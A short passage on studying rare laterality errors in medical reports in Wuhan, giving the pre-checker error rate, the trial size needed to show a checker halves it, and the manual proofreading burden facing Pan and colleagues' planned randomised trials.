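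Rare errors can only be studied in very large trials. In Wuhan, about 0.06% of reports named the wrong side of the body before the checker was in use. A trial would need about 78,000 reports in each group to show that a checker halves that rate. Pan and colleagues plan randomised trials. Their department produces 78,000 reports in about three months, but proofreading that many by hand would take 2,600 hours.
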